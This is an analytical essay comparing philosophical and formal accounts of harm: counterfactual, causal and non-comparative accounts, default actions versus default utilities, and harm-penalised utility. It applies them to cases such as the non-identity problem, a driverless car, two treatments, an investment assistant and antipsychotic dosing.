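Acts that prevent something worse raise a different problem. Richens and colleagues compare two examples. In one, Alice steals $1 of Bob's $2, which stops Eve, a more effective thief, from taking both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. In both cases Bob would have been worse off had Alice done nothing, so on the counterfactual account she benefited him. That may be right about the shooting, but it seems wrong about the theft. But the cases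 have the same causal structure and the same ranking of outcomes, so a formula that uses only these cannot distinguish them.

Part of the difficulty is that "otherwise" is ambiguous. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, although he could also have left Batman alone. The Joker helped Batman if we compare the act with what he would have done instead, but harmed him if we compare it with any better option the Joker had. The second comparison, however, implies that a map app harms every driver to whom it could have shown something more useful.

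### When the act determines who exists

Suppose a woman asks a fertility clinic's program whether to conceive now or wait three months. Because of a medicine she is taking, a child conceived now would have a painful chronic illness but a life well worth living, with a utility of 6. If she waits, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, with a utility of 9. The program tells her to conceive now. This looks like bad advice, but following it does not make the resulting child worse off, because that child would never have existed if the woman had waited.

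This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents it as a conflict between intuitions. An act seems wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody, and giving someone a life that is flawed but worth living does not make things worse for her if she could not have existed without the act. Yet some acts of this kind seem clearly wrong. Large-scale policies raise the same problem. An environmental policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so a responsible policy will probably bring different, better-off people into existence rather than make any particular future person better off.

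A program also needs a utility for the case in which the person never exists, and nobody has one. If the designers enter 0, every life worth living counts as a large benefit to the person who gets it, and the result doesn't show the illness as a harm. They could instead have the program prefer the higher of the two children's utilities, 9 over 6. This gives better advice, but the 3-point difference is not a loss to anyone.

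### Rival accounts

Some philosophers still defend the counterfactual account. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), Justin Klocksiem responds to five objections, including the non-identity objection. Others have looked for a replacement.

On a causal account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off. This differs from the counterfactual account because an event can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Batman's heart attack caused his death, so it harmed him. Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about what causes what, to avoid depending on any particular theory of causation. That is reasonable in a philosophical argument, but a program needs such a theory. Richens and colleagues object that the formal methods for identifying causes themselves use counterfactuals, so the causal account still relies on a counterfactual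 comparison without stating it.

A causal account also needs a definition of "worse off". Zhou defends a historical baseline, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. On this view, Robin suffers no harm when Batman keeps the clubs, because he is as well off as he was before. Weld and Etzioni's program used a similar baseline, comparing files with their state when the user gave the command.

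The historical baseline works poorly when a person is about to improve. Suppose a nurse cancels an infusion that would have raised a patient's utility from 4 to 7, and the patient stays at 4. By this baseline, the nurse has not harmed her, because she is no worse off than before. A defender can reply that the nurse failed to benefit her, which can be just as wrong as harming her, but a hospital that scored only harm would miss that failure. The historical baseline also doesn't help with the fertility clinic, because a child has no earlier level of welfare to compare with.

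Non-comparative accounts use no baseline. Elizabeth Harman holds that causing someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death harms them, whatever the alternative was. On her view, the clinic's advice leads to harm because it leads to a child in pain. Seana Shiffrin also rejects both the historical and the counterfactual comparison. In one of her examples, retold by Beckers and colleagues, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river. Shiffrin counts this as a harm, even though Betty would otherwise have drowned.

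On such an account, robbing the lottery winner is not a harm, because having half a jackpot is not a bad state. But most surgery counts as harmful, so a medical program would need another criterion to identify which operations to avoid. Richens and colleagues add that someone still has to decide which states are bad. In their view, this amounts to choosing a level of utility and calling everything below it bad.

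Here is how the accounts judge the cases so far.

| Case | Counterfactual account | Causal account with a historical baseline | Non-comparative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batman's heart attack | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Theft from a lottery winner | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Nurse cancels the infusion | Harm | No harm | Depends on whether 4 is a bad state |
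| Clinic advises conceiving now | No harm | No harm | Harm |

The heart attack counts as harmless on the counterfactual account because the cannonball would have killed Batman anyway.

Each account gives at least one verdict that many people would reject. Another response is to let the comparison vary with the situation. Alastair Norcross has argued that whether an act counts as harm depends on which alternative the context makes relevant. *Some Acts Really Harm* opposes this view. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that the counterfactual account fails because it evaluates every act by the same criterion, and proposes giving priority to the alternatives relevant to the question at hand. The two formal definitions from 2022 also let the baseline vary, and whoever uses them must supply it.

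### Comparing with a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison, but they compare the action with a default action instead of with the action not happening. Whoever applies the definition chooses the default. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default action, or zero if they would have been no better off.

If the default is that Alice keeps her golf clubs, she does not harm Bob by keeping them. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him by their full value. Medical cases work the same way. Suppose a patient dies because he did not get a treatment that would have saved him. If clinical guidelines required his doctor to give it, the natural default is treatment, so the doctor harmed him. If the only person present was a stranger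 with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment, so the stranger did not harm him, although walking past may still have been wrong.

Preemption is harder to handle. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have, and Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. If we set Alice's action to "don't steal", Eve steals them instead in the causal model. Bob's utility is 0 either way, so the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues call this the total harm. They also define a direct harm, for which we set Alice's action to "don't steal" but keep Eve's action as it actually was. Eve stole nothing, so Bob keeps his clubs, and the direct harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

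Richens and colleagues use the same device to distinguish the thief from the shooter. For Alice's theft of $1, they use the direct harm, which is 2 − 1 = 1. Because Alice fired in order to change what Eve would do, they use the total harm for the shooting, which is 0. The causal model does not determine which measure to use, so the person asking the question has to choose.

### Comparing with a default utility

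Beckers and colleagues use a level of welfare, the default utility, as the comparison instead of an action. They combine it with a formal definition of actual causation, which specifies when one particular event caused another. Roughly, an act caused an outcome if changing the act would have changed the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values.

In the model of Batman's death, his heart stops if he has a heart attack, the cannonball kills him if it hits him while his heart is beating, and he dies if either happens. If we remove only the heart attack, the cannonball kills him. But in reality the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

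Now let x be the act that took place and o its outcome. The utility of the outcome, u(o), runs from 0 to 1, and d is the default utility. The definition has three conditions:

- H1: u(o) < d. The person ends up below the default.
- H2: There is an alternative act x′ and an outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′). The act caused a worse outcome in place of a better one.
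- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have led to with nothing held fixed. The alternative would not in fact have turned out worse.

An act that meets H1 and H2 harms the person, and one that also meets H3 for the same alternative strictly harms her.

The golf clubs example shows why H1 is needed. Batman caused Robin to go without clubs by keeping them, so H2 holds, but if the default is having no clubs, Robin isn't below it and Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin has caddied for Batman for years and received a set every season, the default is plausibly higher, in which case Batman harms him. H2 matters when nobody could have reached the default. Suppose surgery can give a patient only temporary relief from a disease that will otherwise kill him. Even after a successful operation, he is below the default of a healthy life, but the surgeon has not harmed him, because no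 alternative would have been better.

### The car that steers into a fence

Beckers and colleagues apply these conditions to a driverless car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the system allows him 10 seconds to take over, and the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which hurts Bob much less than hitting the stationary car would have.

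Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and that the default utility is 1. The manufacturer has given the software two options in this situation, steering into the fence or doing nothing.

| What the car does | What we hold fixed | Result | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers into the fence (what happened) | | Hits the fence | 0.5 |
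| Nothing | That it doesn't hit the other car | No collision | 1 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Hits the other car | 0 |

Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default of 1, so H1 holds. In reality the car did not hit the stationary car. If we hold that fixed and have the software do nothing, Bob is unhurt, so H2 also holds and the car harmed him. H3 compares 0.5 with the utility Bob would actually have had if the software had done nothing, which is 0, so H3 fails and the harm was not strict. The manufacturer can therefore admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified because the alternative was worse.

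Bob thinks the software had a third option, alerting him. He says he would then have swerved into the oncoming lane and back, unhurt. If he is right, alerting him leads to a utility of 1 with nothing held fixed, so H3 holds for that alternative and the car strictly harmed him.

The definition clarifies what the disagreement is about, but it doesn't settle who is right, and Beckers and colleagues do not claim that it does. One issue is whether Bob could have reacted within 8 seconds, a factual question on which driving simulator tests would give some evidence. The other is whether alerting him counts as an option if the manufacturer never built it into the software. If only built-in options count, a manufacturer could avoid findings of strict harm by building cars that can do less, which seems a good reason to let others decide which options count.

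### The dispute between the two groups

Beckers and colleagues object that if we measure harm against a default action, anyone who performs the default counts as doing no harm. Suppose Maria's clinic followed its guidelines in prescribing the migraine drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, we compare her bad month with itself, and the harm is 3 − 3 = 0. If we instead use a default utility of 6, the drug harmed her, because her utility of 3 is below the default and she would have had 6 without the drug.

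Richens and colleagues reply that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of the default action, which is only a point of comparison. Every action is harmless compared with itself, just as every treatment has an average effect of zero compared with itself. To find out whether the drug harmed Maria, we should compare it with no drug, which gives a harm of 3. I think their logic is right, but the objection still matters in practice, because a clinic that chooses its own baseline has an obvious reason to choose its guidelines as that baseline.

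They also give cases in which a default utility leads to the wrong verdict. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. If the officer tries, an enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier, and if he doesn't, another sharpshooter will. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him, so it seems odd to say that staying put harmed him. But the first sharpshooter never fired, and if we hold that fixed and send the officer into the water, the soldier lives. H1 and H2 both hold, given a default of staying alive. H3 holds too, because the soldier's utility is 0 whether or not the officer swims out. Staying put therefore counts as harm, although the same step of holding a fact fixed gave the right answer about Batman's heart attack.

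In another case, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him. Eve would not have dared to rob him if he had been holding a club. To count the robbery as a harm, we have to set the default utility above the utility of being robbed. But then Alice harmed Bob too, because he is below the default and would have been better off with her clubs. Beckers and colleagues let the default utility vary with the circumstances, but in any one set of circumstances the same default applies to everyone's acts. With default actions, we can give Alice and Eve separate defaults.

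A default utility can also miss a harm that someone else compensates for. Suppose Bob has $100, Alice steals $50 of it, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50. Bob ends with $100, so if the default is $100, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To count the theft as a harm, we would need a default above $100, and it is hard to see why Bob should expect more than he started with. The direct harm, which holds Eve's gift fixed, is $50.

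The other complaint is that testing H2 can take too much computing time. A program may have to try every alternative act together with every set of variables it could hold fixed. With 20 other variables there are 2²⁰ such sets, or just over a million, and each extra variable doubles the number. Beckers and colleagues accept that the problem is intractable in general, but expect the models people use to assess harm to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt this. Even their own simple model of drug doses lets the dose and the change in symptoms take any value within a continuous range, so a program cannot list all the possibilities.

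Beckers and colleagues, in turn, fairly object that Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing which effects to hold fixed when measuring direct harm, so a modeller has a lot of freedom to get the answer she wants. A default action is still the more practical choice for software that has to score thousands of possible actions. The test with H1 to H3 is feasible for an inquiry into a single crash, which involves few variables and has more time.

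### What people are owed

Neither group gives a method for choosing the default, which is hard to do, as an example about tipping shows. Batman decides not to tip his waiter at a restaurant. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, Beckers and colleagues set the default to the waiter's utility with a tip, so Batman harms him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is lower and Batman does no harm. If the waiter's utility in both countries is 0.7 with the tip and 0.6 without it, the verdicts differ only because the default d is 0.7 in the first country and 0.6 in the second.

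That number could be what waiters usually get, which we can look up, or what they are entitled to, which is a moral judgement. The two readings give the same answer for the American waiter, but they can give different answers in other cases. Suppose a hospital has long given one group of patients too little pain relief. If the default is the usual level of relief, a program that continues the practice harms nobody. To count the undertreatment as harm, the designers have to say that these patients are owed more than they usually get.

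The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, argues that one can harm a person by denying him what is due to him, because he is then worse off than he should be. This explains the examples of the waiter and the prepaid golf clubs, but it makes harm hard to separate from wrongdoing. Diberardino and colleagues want to keep the two separate. In one of their examples, an automated system justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, which harms her without wronging her. If the baseline is what she is owed, and nobody owes her the job, the layoff does not count as a harm, and avoiding harm gives no reason to soften it.

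Some disputes about automated systems are about which comparison to use. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. His family compare the system's reading with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy count. Both sides may agree on every fact about the scan, and more data will not settle whether the patient was owed the best available policy or the diagnosis a doctor would have made.

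A designer can at least state the baseline next to the score, and give the score against more than one baseline. Maria's drug left her 3 points worse off than no drug would have, but no worse off than following the guidelines would have, and a reader who sees both figures can tell what the clinic is claiming. For a video feed, the possible baselines include having no account, seeing the most recent posts, and last month's ranking. A platform that chose last month's ranking as its default action would score zero harm by leaving the ranking unchanged, even if that ranking was harming users.

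## Calculating expected harm and benefit from a causal model

With a measure of welfare and a default action, a designer can use a causal model to calculate each option's expected harm and expected benefit. Richens and colleagues define both quantities and work out how a program's choices change when it gives harm extra weight.

### The formulas term by term

Write a for the action, ā for the default action, x for what the program knows about the person beforehand, and y for the outcome. U is the person's utility. The harm that the action caused is

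h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the person might have had under the default action. P(y* | a, x, y) is the probability of that outcome given everything that actually happened, and we need the causal model to calculate it. The last factor is the utility the person would have had minus the utility she got, or zero if she would have been no better off. The formula for benefit swaps the two utilities:

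b(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y*))

For Maria, a is taking the migraine drug, ā is not taking it, and y is her bad month, worth 3. Without the drug, she would certainly have had a month worth 6, so the harm is 3 and the benefit is 0. Suppose instead that without the drug she had an equal chance of a month worth 6 or a month with a severe attack, worth 2. The harm would then be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the benefit would be 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is not subtracted from the harm.

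To judge an action in advance, we average over the outcomes it could lead to. If every patient at Maria's clinic would have a month worth 6 without the drug, nine in ten gain 2 points from it and one in ten loses 3. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the expected harm is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The difference between them, 1.5, is the drug's average effect. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

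expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of a − expected utility of ā

For any pair of actual and counterfactual outcomes, the person has a gain, a loss, or neither, and the gain minus the loss equals the difference between the two utilities. Averaging over all the pairs gives the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which therefore equals the difference in expected utility.

Expected harm combines how many people lose with how much they lose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with programs that make a series of decisions, distinguishes the harm rate from the harm value. The harm rate is the share of people who do worse under an action than they would have done under another, and the harm value is the expected loss. Maria's drug has a harm rate of 0.1 and a harm value of 0.3. If sensitive patients lost 6 points instead of 3, the harm value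 would double without any change in the harm rate.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

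In the causal model, three independent traits determine whether a patient lives under each action. She is robust, meaning she would recover without treatment, with probability 0.5, resistant to treatment 1 with probability 0.4, and allergic to treatment 2 with probability 0.2. Untreated patients live if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 live if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 live if they are not allergic. The default action is no treatment, and utility is 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies.

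| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

The second row gives the expected benefit and the third row gives the expected harm. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. A program that compares only survival rates cannot distinguish the treatments, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

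The formula also applies to a single death. If a patient dies after treatment 2, we know she was allergic but not whether she was robust. The probability that she would have lived untreated is 0.5, so the harm is 0.5. One in five patients given treatment 2 dies, so the expected harm across all of them is again 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

This figure depends on the assumption that allergy is equally common among robust patients and the rest. If all the allergic patients were robust, treatment 2 would have a harm of 0.2 and a benefit of 0.5. If none of them were, the harm would be 0 and the benefit 0.3. Survival is 80% in every case, so we could not learn which is true from a trial's survival rates.

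### Giving harm extra weight

To make a program avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace utility with a harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y)

The weight λ (lambda) is the program's harm aversion. With λ = 0, the program maximises ordinary expected utility. Because expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility, maximising the average of V is the same as maximising expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm. The program therefore chooses an option with one more unit of expected harm only if it also brings at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit. When it chooses a course of treatment over time, it subtracts the penalty at every step.

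With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and no treatment scores 0.5. Treatment 1 scores highest for any positive λ. If treatment 2 were the only one available, the program would still use it for any λ below 3, because its benefit is four times its harm.

Similar rules appear in a dispute about precision medicine, which tries to fit treatment to the individual patient. The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the positions. Dawid and Senn defend treating whenever the average effect is positive, which amounts to λ = 0. Mueller and Pearl want to count a death that treatment causes as worse than one it fails to prevent, which amounts to a positive λ.

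A positive λ can make the program choose a treatment that saves fewer patients. Suppose treatment 1 saved only 75% of patients, still without killing anyone who would have lived. With λ = 1, it would score 0.75 and treatment 2 would score 0.7, so the program would choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die than with treatment 2. A patient who wants only to survive, and doesn't know whether she is allergic, should prefer treatment 2. The case for a positive λ must therefore rest on some other consideration, such as the idea that a doctor is more responsible for deaths she causes than for deaths she fails to prevent. People who reject that idea have little reason to set λ above zero.

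### The investment assistant

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion, which penalises uncertainty about the outcome whatever its source. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to the return she would have had, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. The default is to leave the investment alone, and utility is the return in dollars.

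For normally distributed outcomes, Richens and colleagues derive a direct formula for expected harm. Let m be the average gain over the default, and s the difference between the standard deviations of the action and the default, ignoring its sign. If the same luck determines both the actual and the counterfactual outcome, then

expected harm = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. Doubling Alice's investment adds $100 to both the mean and the standard deviation, so its expected harm is 100 × 0.242 − 100 × 0.159, or about $8.30. The harm comes from the cases in which the investment loses money and doubling it doubles the loss.

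The table compares an assistant that maximises mean return − 0.0032 × variance with one that maximises mean return − 15 × expected harm. Amounts are in dollars.

| Action | Mean return | Standard deviation | Risk-averse score | Expected harm | Harm-averse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 100 | 100 | 68 | 0 | 100 |
| Multiply by 1.56 | 156 | 156 | 78.1 | 5 | 86 |
| Multiply by 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | −10,800 | 158 | −375 |
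| Make the trade | 110 | 100 | 78 | 0 | 110 |
| Cancel | 80 | 0 | 80 | 51 | −680 |

The risk-averse assistant cancels the investment, and the harm-averse one makes the trade. As the weight on variance rises, the risk-averse assistant multiplies the investment by less and less, down to 1.6, and then switches straight to cancelling. It doesn't make the trade at any weight, even though the trade leaves Alice $10 better off whatever the market does. Variance includes risk that Alice would have faced without the assistant, and the assistant gives up her expected profit to remove that risk.

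This is a real difference, but the example makes risk aversion look worse than it is. The risk-averse assistant always rates the trade $10 above leaving the investment alone, and rejects it only because another option scores higher. Alice may also want the investment cancelled. If she hates uncertainty, her return in dollars is the wrong measure of her utility, and the harms need to be recalculated.

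Harm aversion also gives weak protection against large gambles with good odds. With λ below about 11.9, the harm-averse assistant multiplies the investment by 20 because the expected gain is so large. A $100 loss for Alice then becomes a $2,000 loss. Protecting her from this requires limiting risk as well as harm.

### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They take their model from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who combined five trials in schizoaffective patients. The trials scored symptoms on the PANSS, a scale with 30 items that each run from 1 to 7. In the model, a patient's improvement at a dose of a milligrams a day is

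y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + noise

where f(a) is a curve that rises slowly at low doses and faster at higher ones. On average θ₁ is 0.937 and θ₂ is −1.156, so the improvement levels off and then shrinks as the dose rises. Both coefficients also vary randomly, and for some combinations of values the drug makes symptoms worse. The default action is a dose of zero, and utility is the improvement in symptoms.

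A program that maximises the average improvement picks 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also find that a still lower dose reduces expected harm by 90% and the improvement by only 2%. The table shows what their formula and parameters imply for these doses.

| Dose (mg a day) | Average improvement (points) | Expected harm (points) | Score with λ = 100 |
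|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 | 10.40 | 0.0052 | 9.88 |
| 17.3 | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 10.19 |
| 16.3 | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 10.14 |

The 90% reduction is a reduction in a very small amount of expected harm. At 19.3 mg, the model implies that about 4 patients in 1,000 are worse off than they would be without the drug, by little more than a point on average. Lowering the dose to 16.3 mg reduces average improvement by 0.21 points and expected harm by less than 0.005 points, which is why λ has to be so large before the choice of dose changes much. Richens and colleagues defend a large weight on the ground that medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm.

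Another limitation is that the model counts only symptoms, so a side effect that doesn't change the PANSS score is not a harm. The data are also limited. Crippa and Orsini report that the five trials gave the average change in each dose group. These averages don't show how the same patient would have done on another dose, so Richens and colleagues have to assume that the random variation in the coefficients describes differences between patients. The example shows that the calculation is feasible, but I wouldn't use it to set anyone's dose.

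### Objectives based on outcomes alone

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that limits how far a designer can avoid these calculations by choosing a better objective. It covers every objective that maximizes the average of a score J(a, x, y), which depends on the action, circumstances and outcome. Examples include expected utility and a reward learned from human feedback. J can also penalize particular actions, for instance by scoring a death after treatment 2 lower than a death after treatment 1.

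An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. According to the theorem, for any objective J there is some change in the environment after which maximising J can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the program retrains in the new environment. The main condition is that, for the default action and two others, the best result of each must be better than the worst result of the others.

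We can adapt the example of the two treatments to show how the proof works. Suppose a program has to choose one of them. In the original environment, treatment 2 kills 10 patients in 100 who would have lived untreated, and treatment 1 kills none. In a changed environment, treatment 1 kills the 10 and treatment 2 kills none, but 80 patients in 100 still survive under each treatment. Since J depends only on how often each outcome follows each action, the treatments' scores don't change. If J gives treatment 1 the higher score, the program chooses the more harmful treatment in the changed environment. If J gives treatment 2 the higher score, the program chooses the more harmful treatment in the original environment. If the scores are equal, the program could choose the more harmful treatment in either environment.

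The harm-penalised utility avoids this, because it never ranks an option above another that has less harm and at least as much utility. However, the theorem proves that a damaging change exists but does not give its probability, so a hospital program could run for decades without encountering one.

The result for expected utility also relies on exact ties. A program that maximises expected utility never picks an option when another has higher expected utility, so it can be strictly harmful only when two options tie and it picks the more harmful one. If treatment 2 saved 81% of patients instead of 80%, choosing it would no longer count as strictly harmful, although anyone with λ above 0.1 would still prefer treatment 1. Programs with other objectives can be strictly harmful without a tie. For example, Alice's risk-averse assistant cancels her investment even though the trade has a higher mean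 return and causes no harm.

A more serious limitation is that the change in the proof leaves every outcome rate as it was, so a harm-averse program could not detect it from those rates either. Richens and colleagues assume that the program has the correct causal model both before and after the change, and they acknowledge that this is unlikely in complex settings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to an AI system's internal model, so a high λ won't protect people with the allergy if that model is wrong about who has it.

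### Comparing several options with one another

With a fixed default action, each option has a single expected harm, so the options can always be ranked consistently. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) points out that if we instead compare options in pairs, the ranking by counterfactual harm can be intransitive, or run in a circle, when outcomes have more than two levels. Suppose three treatments give the following utilities to three equally large groups of patients.

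| Group | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Choosing A over B leaves only the second group worse off, while choosing B over A leaves the other two worse off, so A is less harmful than B by this count. By the same count, B is less harmful than C, and C is less harmful than A. A program that always switched to the less harmful treatment would therefore never stop switching.

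A counterfactual score can still be coherent. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) let the utility of a decision depend on both what happened and what would have happened under the alternatives. They prove that maximising its expected value satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty, provided that the options are described to include what would have happened under each alternative. Someone who looks only at the actual outcomes may still see the program's preferences change with the menu of options.

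### How "Quantifying Harm" measures a loss

Beckers and colleagues compare an action with every available alternative, not just with a default action. They put a number on their earlier definition of harm, which uses a default utility d. If o is the actual outcome and o′ the outcome under an alternative, the amount of harm is

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

calculated for the alternative that makes it largest. As before, we may hold some facts fixed when we work out o′, and the harm is zero if the act did not cause the outcome.

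For example, suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, a 20% tip is customary, and each dollar of tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so d = 0.2. If Alice has only $5 to tip with and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because $5 is the most she could have left. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more causes no harm, although the waiter would prefer all $30.

For the two treatments, this definition gives very different figures from those of Richens and colleagues. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at that of being cured, since effective treatments exist. Treatment 2 kills allergic patients before the disease can, so it causes all 20 deaths per 100 patients, including those of patients who would have died untreated. Treatment 1 also leaves 20 dead. Of these, 16 would have lived on treatment 2, so giving them treatment 1 harmed them. The other 4 were allergic and would have died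 whatever the doctor did. By the same reasoning, withholding treatment harms 46 of the 50 patients who die without it.

| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 46 | 16 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues object that because the default action always counts as harmless, avoiding harm would mean preferring no treatment to treatment 2. This is a good objection to minimising harm alone, but it doesn't apply to the harm-penalised utility when λ is below 3, because that utility is then higher for treatment 2 than for no treatment.

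Richens and colleagues reply that doctors usually measure a drug's harm against a placebo or no treatment. When a drug works less well for some patients than another drug would, doctors call it less effective for those patients, not harmful. The figure of 16 for treatment 1 also depends on which other treatments are available. If the hospital ran out of treatment 2, treatment 1 would count as harming nobody, even though its effect on each patient would be the same. I think the comparison with no treatment is more useful for a drug label, but a family asking whether the doctor chose badly may care more about the comparison with the best alternative.

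The two approaches also treat benefit differently. Beckers and colleagues allow a range of default utilities, so a person is harmed only if their utility falls below the range and benefits only if it rises above it. In their example, people expect a birthday gift worth between $15 and $20, so a cheaper gift counts as a harm and a more expensive one as a benefit. If the range for Maria's clinic is 5 to 7, a month worth 3 is a harm of 2 and a month worth 8 is a benefit of 1. The drug's expected benefit is then 0.9 and its expected harm 0.2. Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.7, but the average effect is still 1.5, so the identity that Richens and colleagues prove no longer holds.

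### Uncertain outcomes

When the outcome is uncertain, the simplest way to calculate expected harm is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. Beckers and colleagues show that which option is less harmful can then depend on the default. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 99% chance of curing her (utility 1) and a 1% chance of killing her (utility 0). If the default is full health, medication has an expected harm of 0.5 and surgery 0.01, so surgery is less harmful. If she has grown used to life on medication and the default is 0.5, medication is less harmful, with an expected harm of 0 compared with 0.005 for surgery.

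They consider the second result sensible because it favours an option that is certain to be good enough. But a rule that only minimises harm would still select medication if the risk of death were one in a billion, because it doesn't count the benefit of the cure. With medication as the default, maximising the harm-penalised utility selects surgery at the 1% risk unless λ is above 98.

Beckers and colleagues also think expected harm sometimes conflicts with what people want. In their example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, driving at the limit has an expected harm of about 0.5 and driving more slowly about 0.1. Most people nevertheless want a car that drives at the limit.

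To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues apply a weighting function w to the probabilities before multiplying. If w turns a chance of one in two million into 0, driving at the limit has no weighted harm, and the slower car comes out worse because of the delay. This may describe how people think, but it is a poor reason for a manufacturer to ignore the risk. Over a billion trips, the faster policy would cause about 500 more fatal crashes. People can also give a small risk too much weight. Beckers and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that more people died as a result. They accept that policymakers have to decide how far to follow such reactions.

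### Harm to many people

Beckers and colleagues score a policy by first adding up the expected harm to each person. In their example, a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Maximising total utility seems to favour killing him. They reply that if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

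This answer works only if each patient's default is the death they face without a transplant. If their default is to stay alive, each of them ends up below it by dying, and taking Billy's organs would have prevented that, so the definition counts leaving Billy alone as a harm to all five. But choosing death as the default already assumes that nobody owes the patients Billy's organs.

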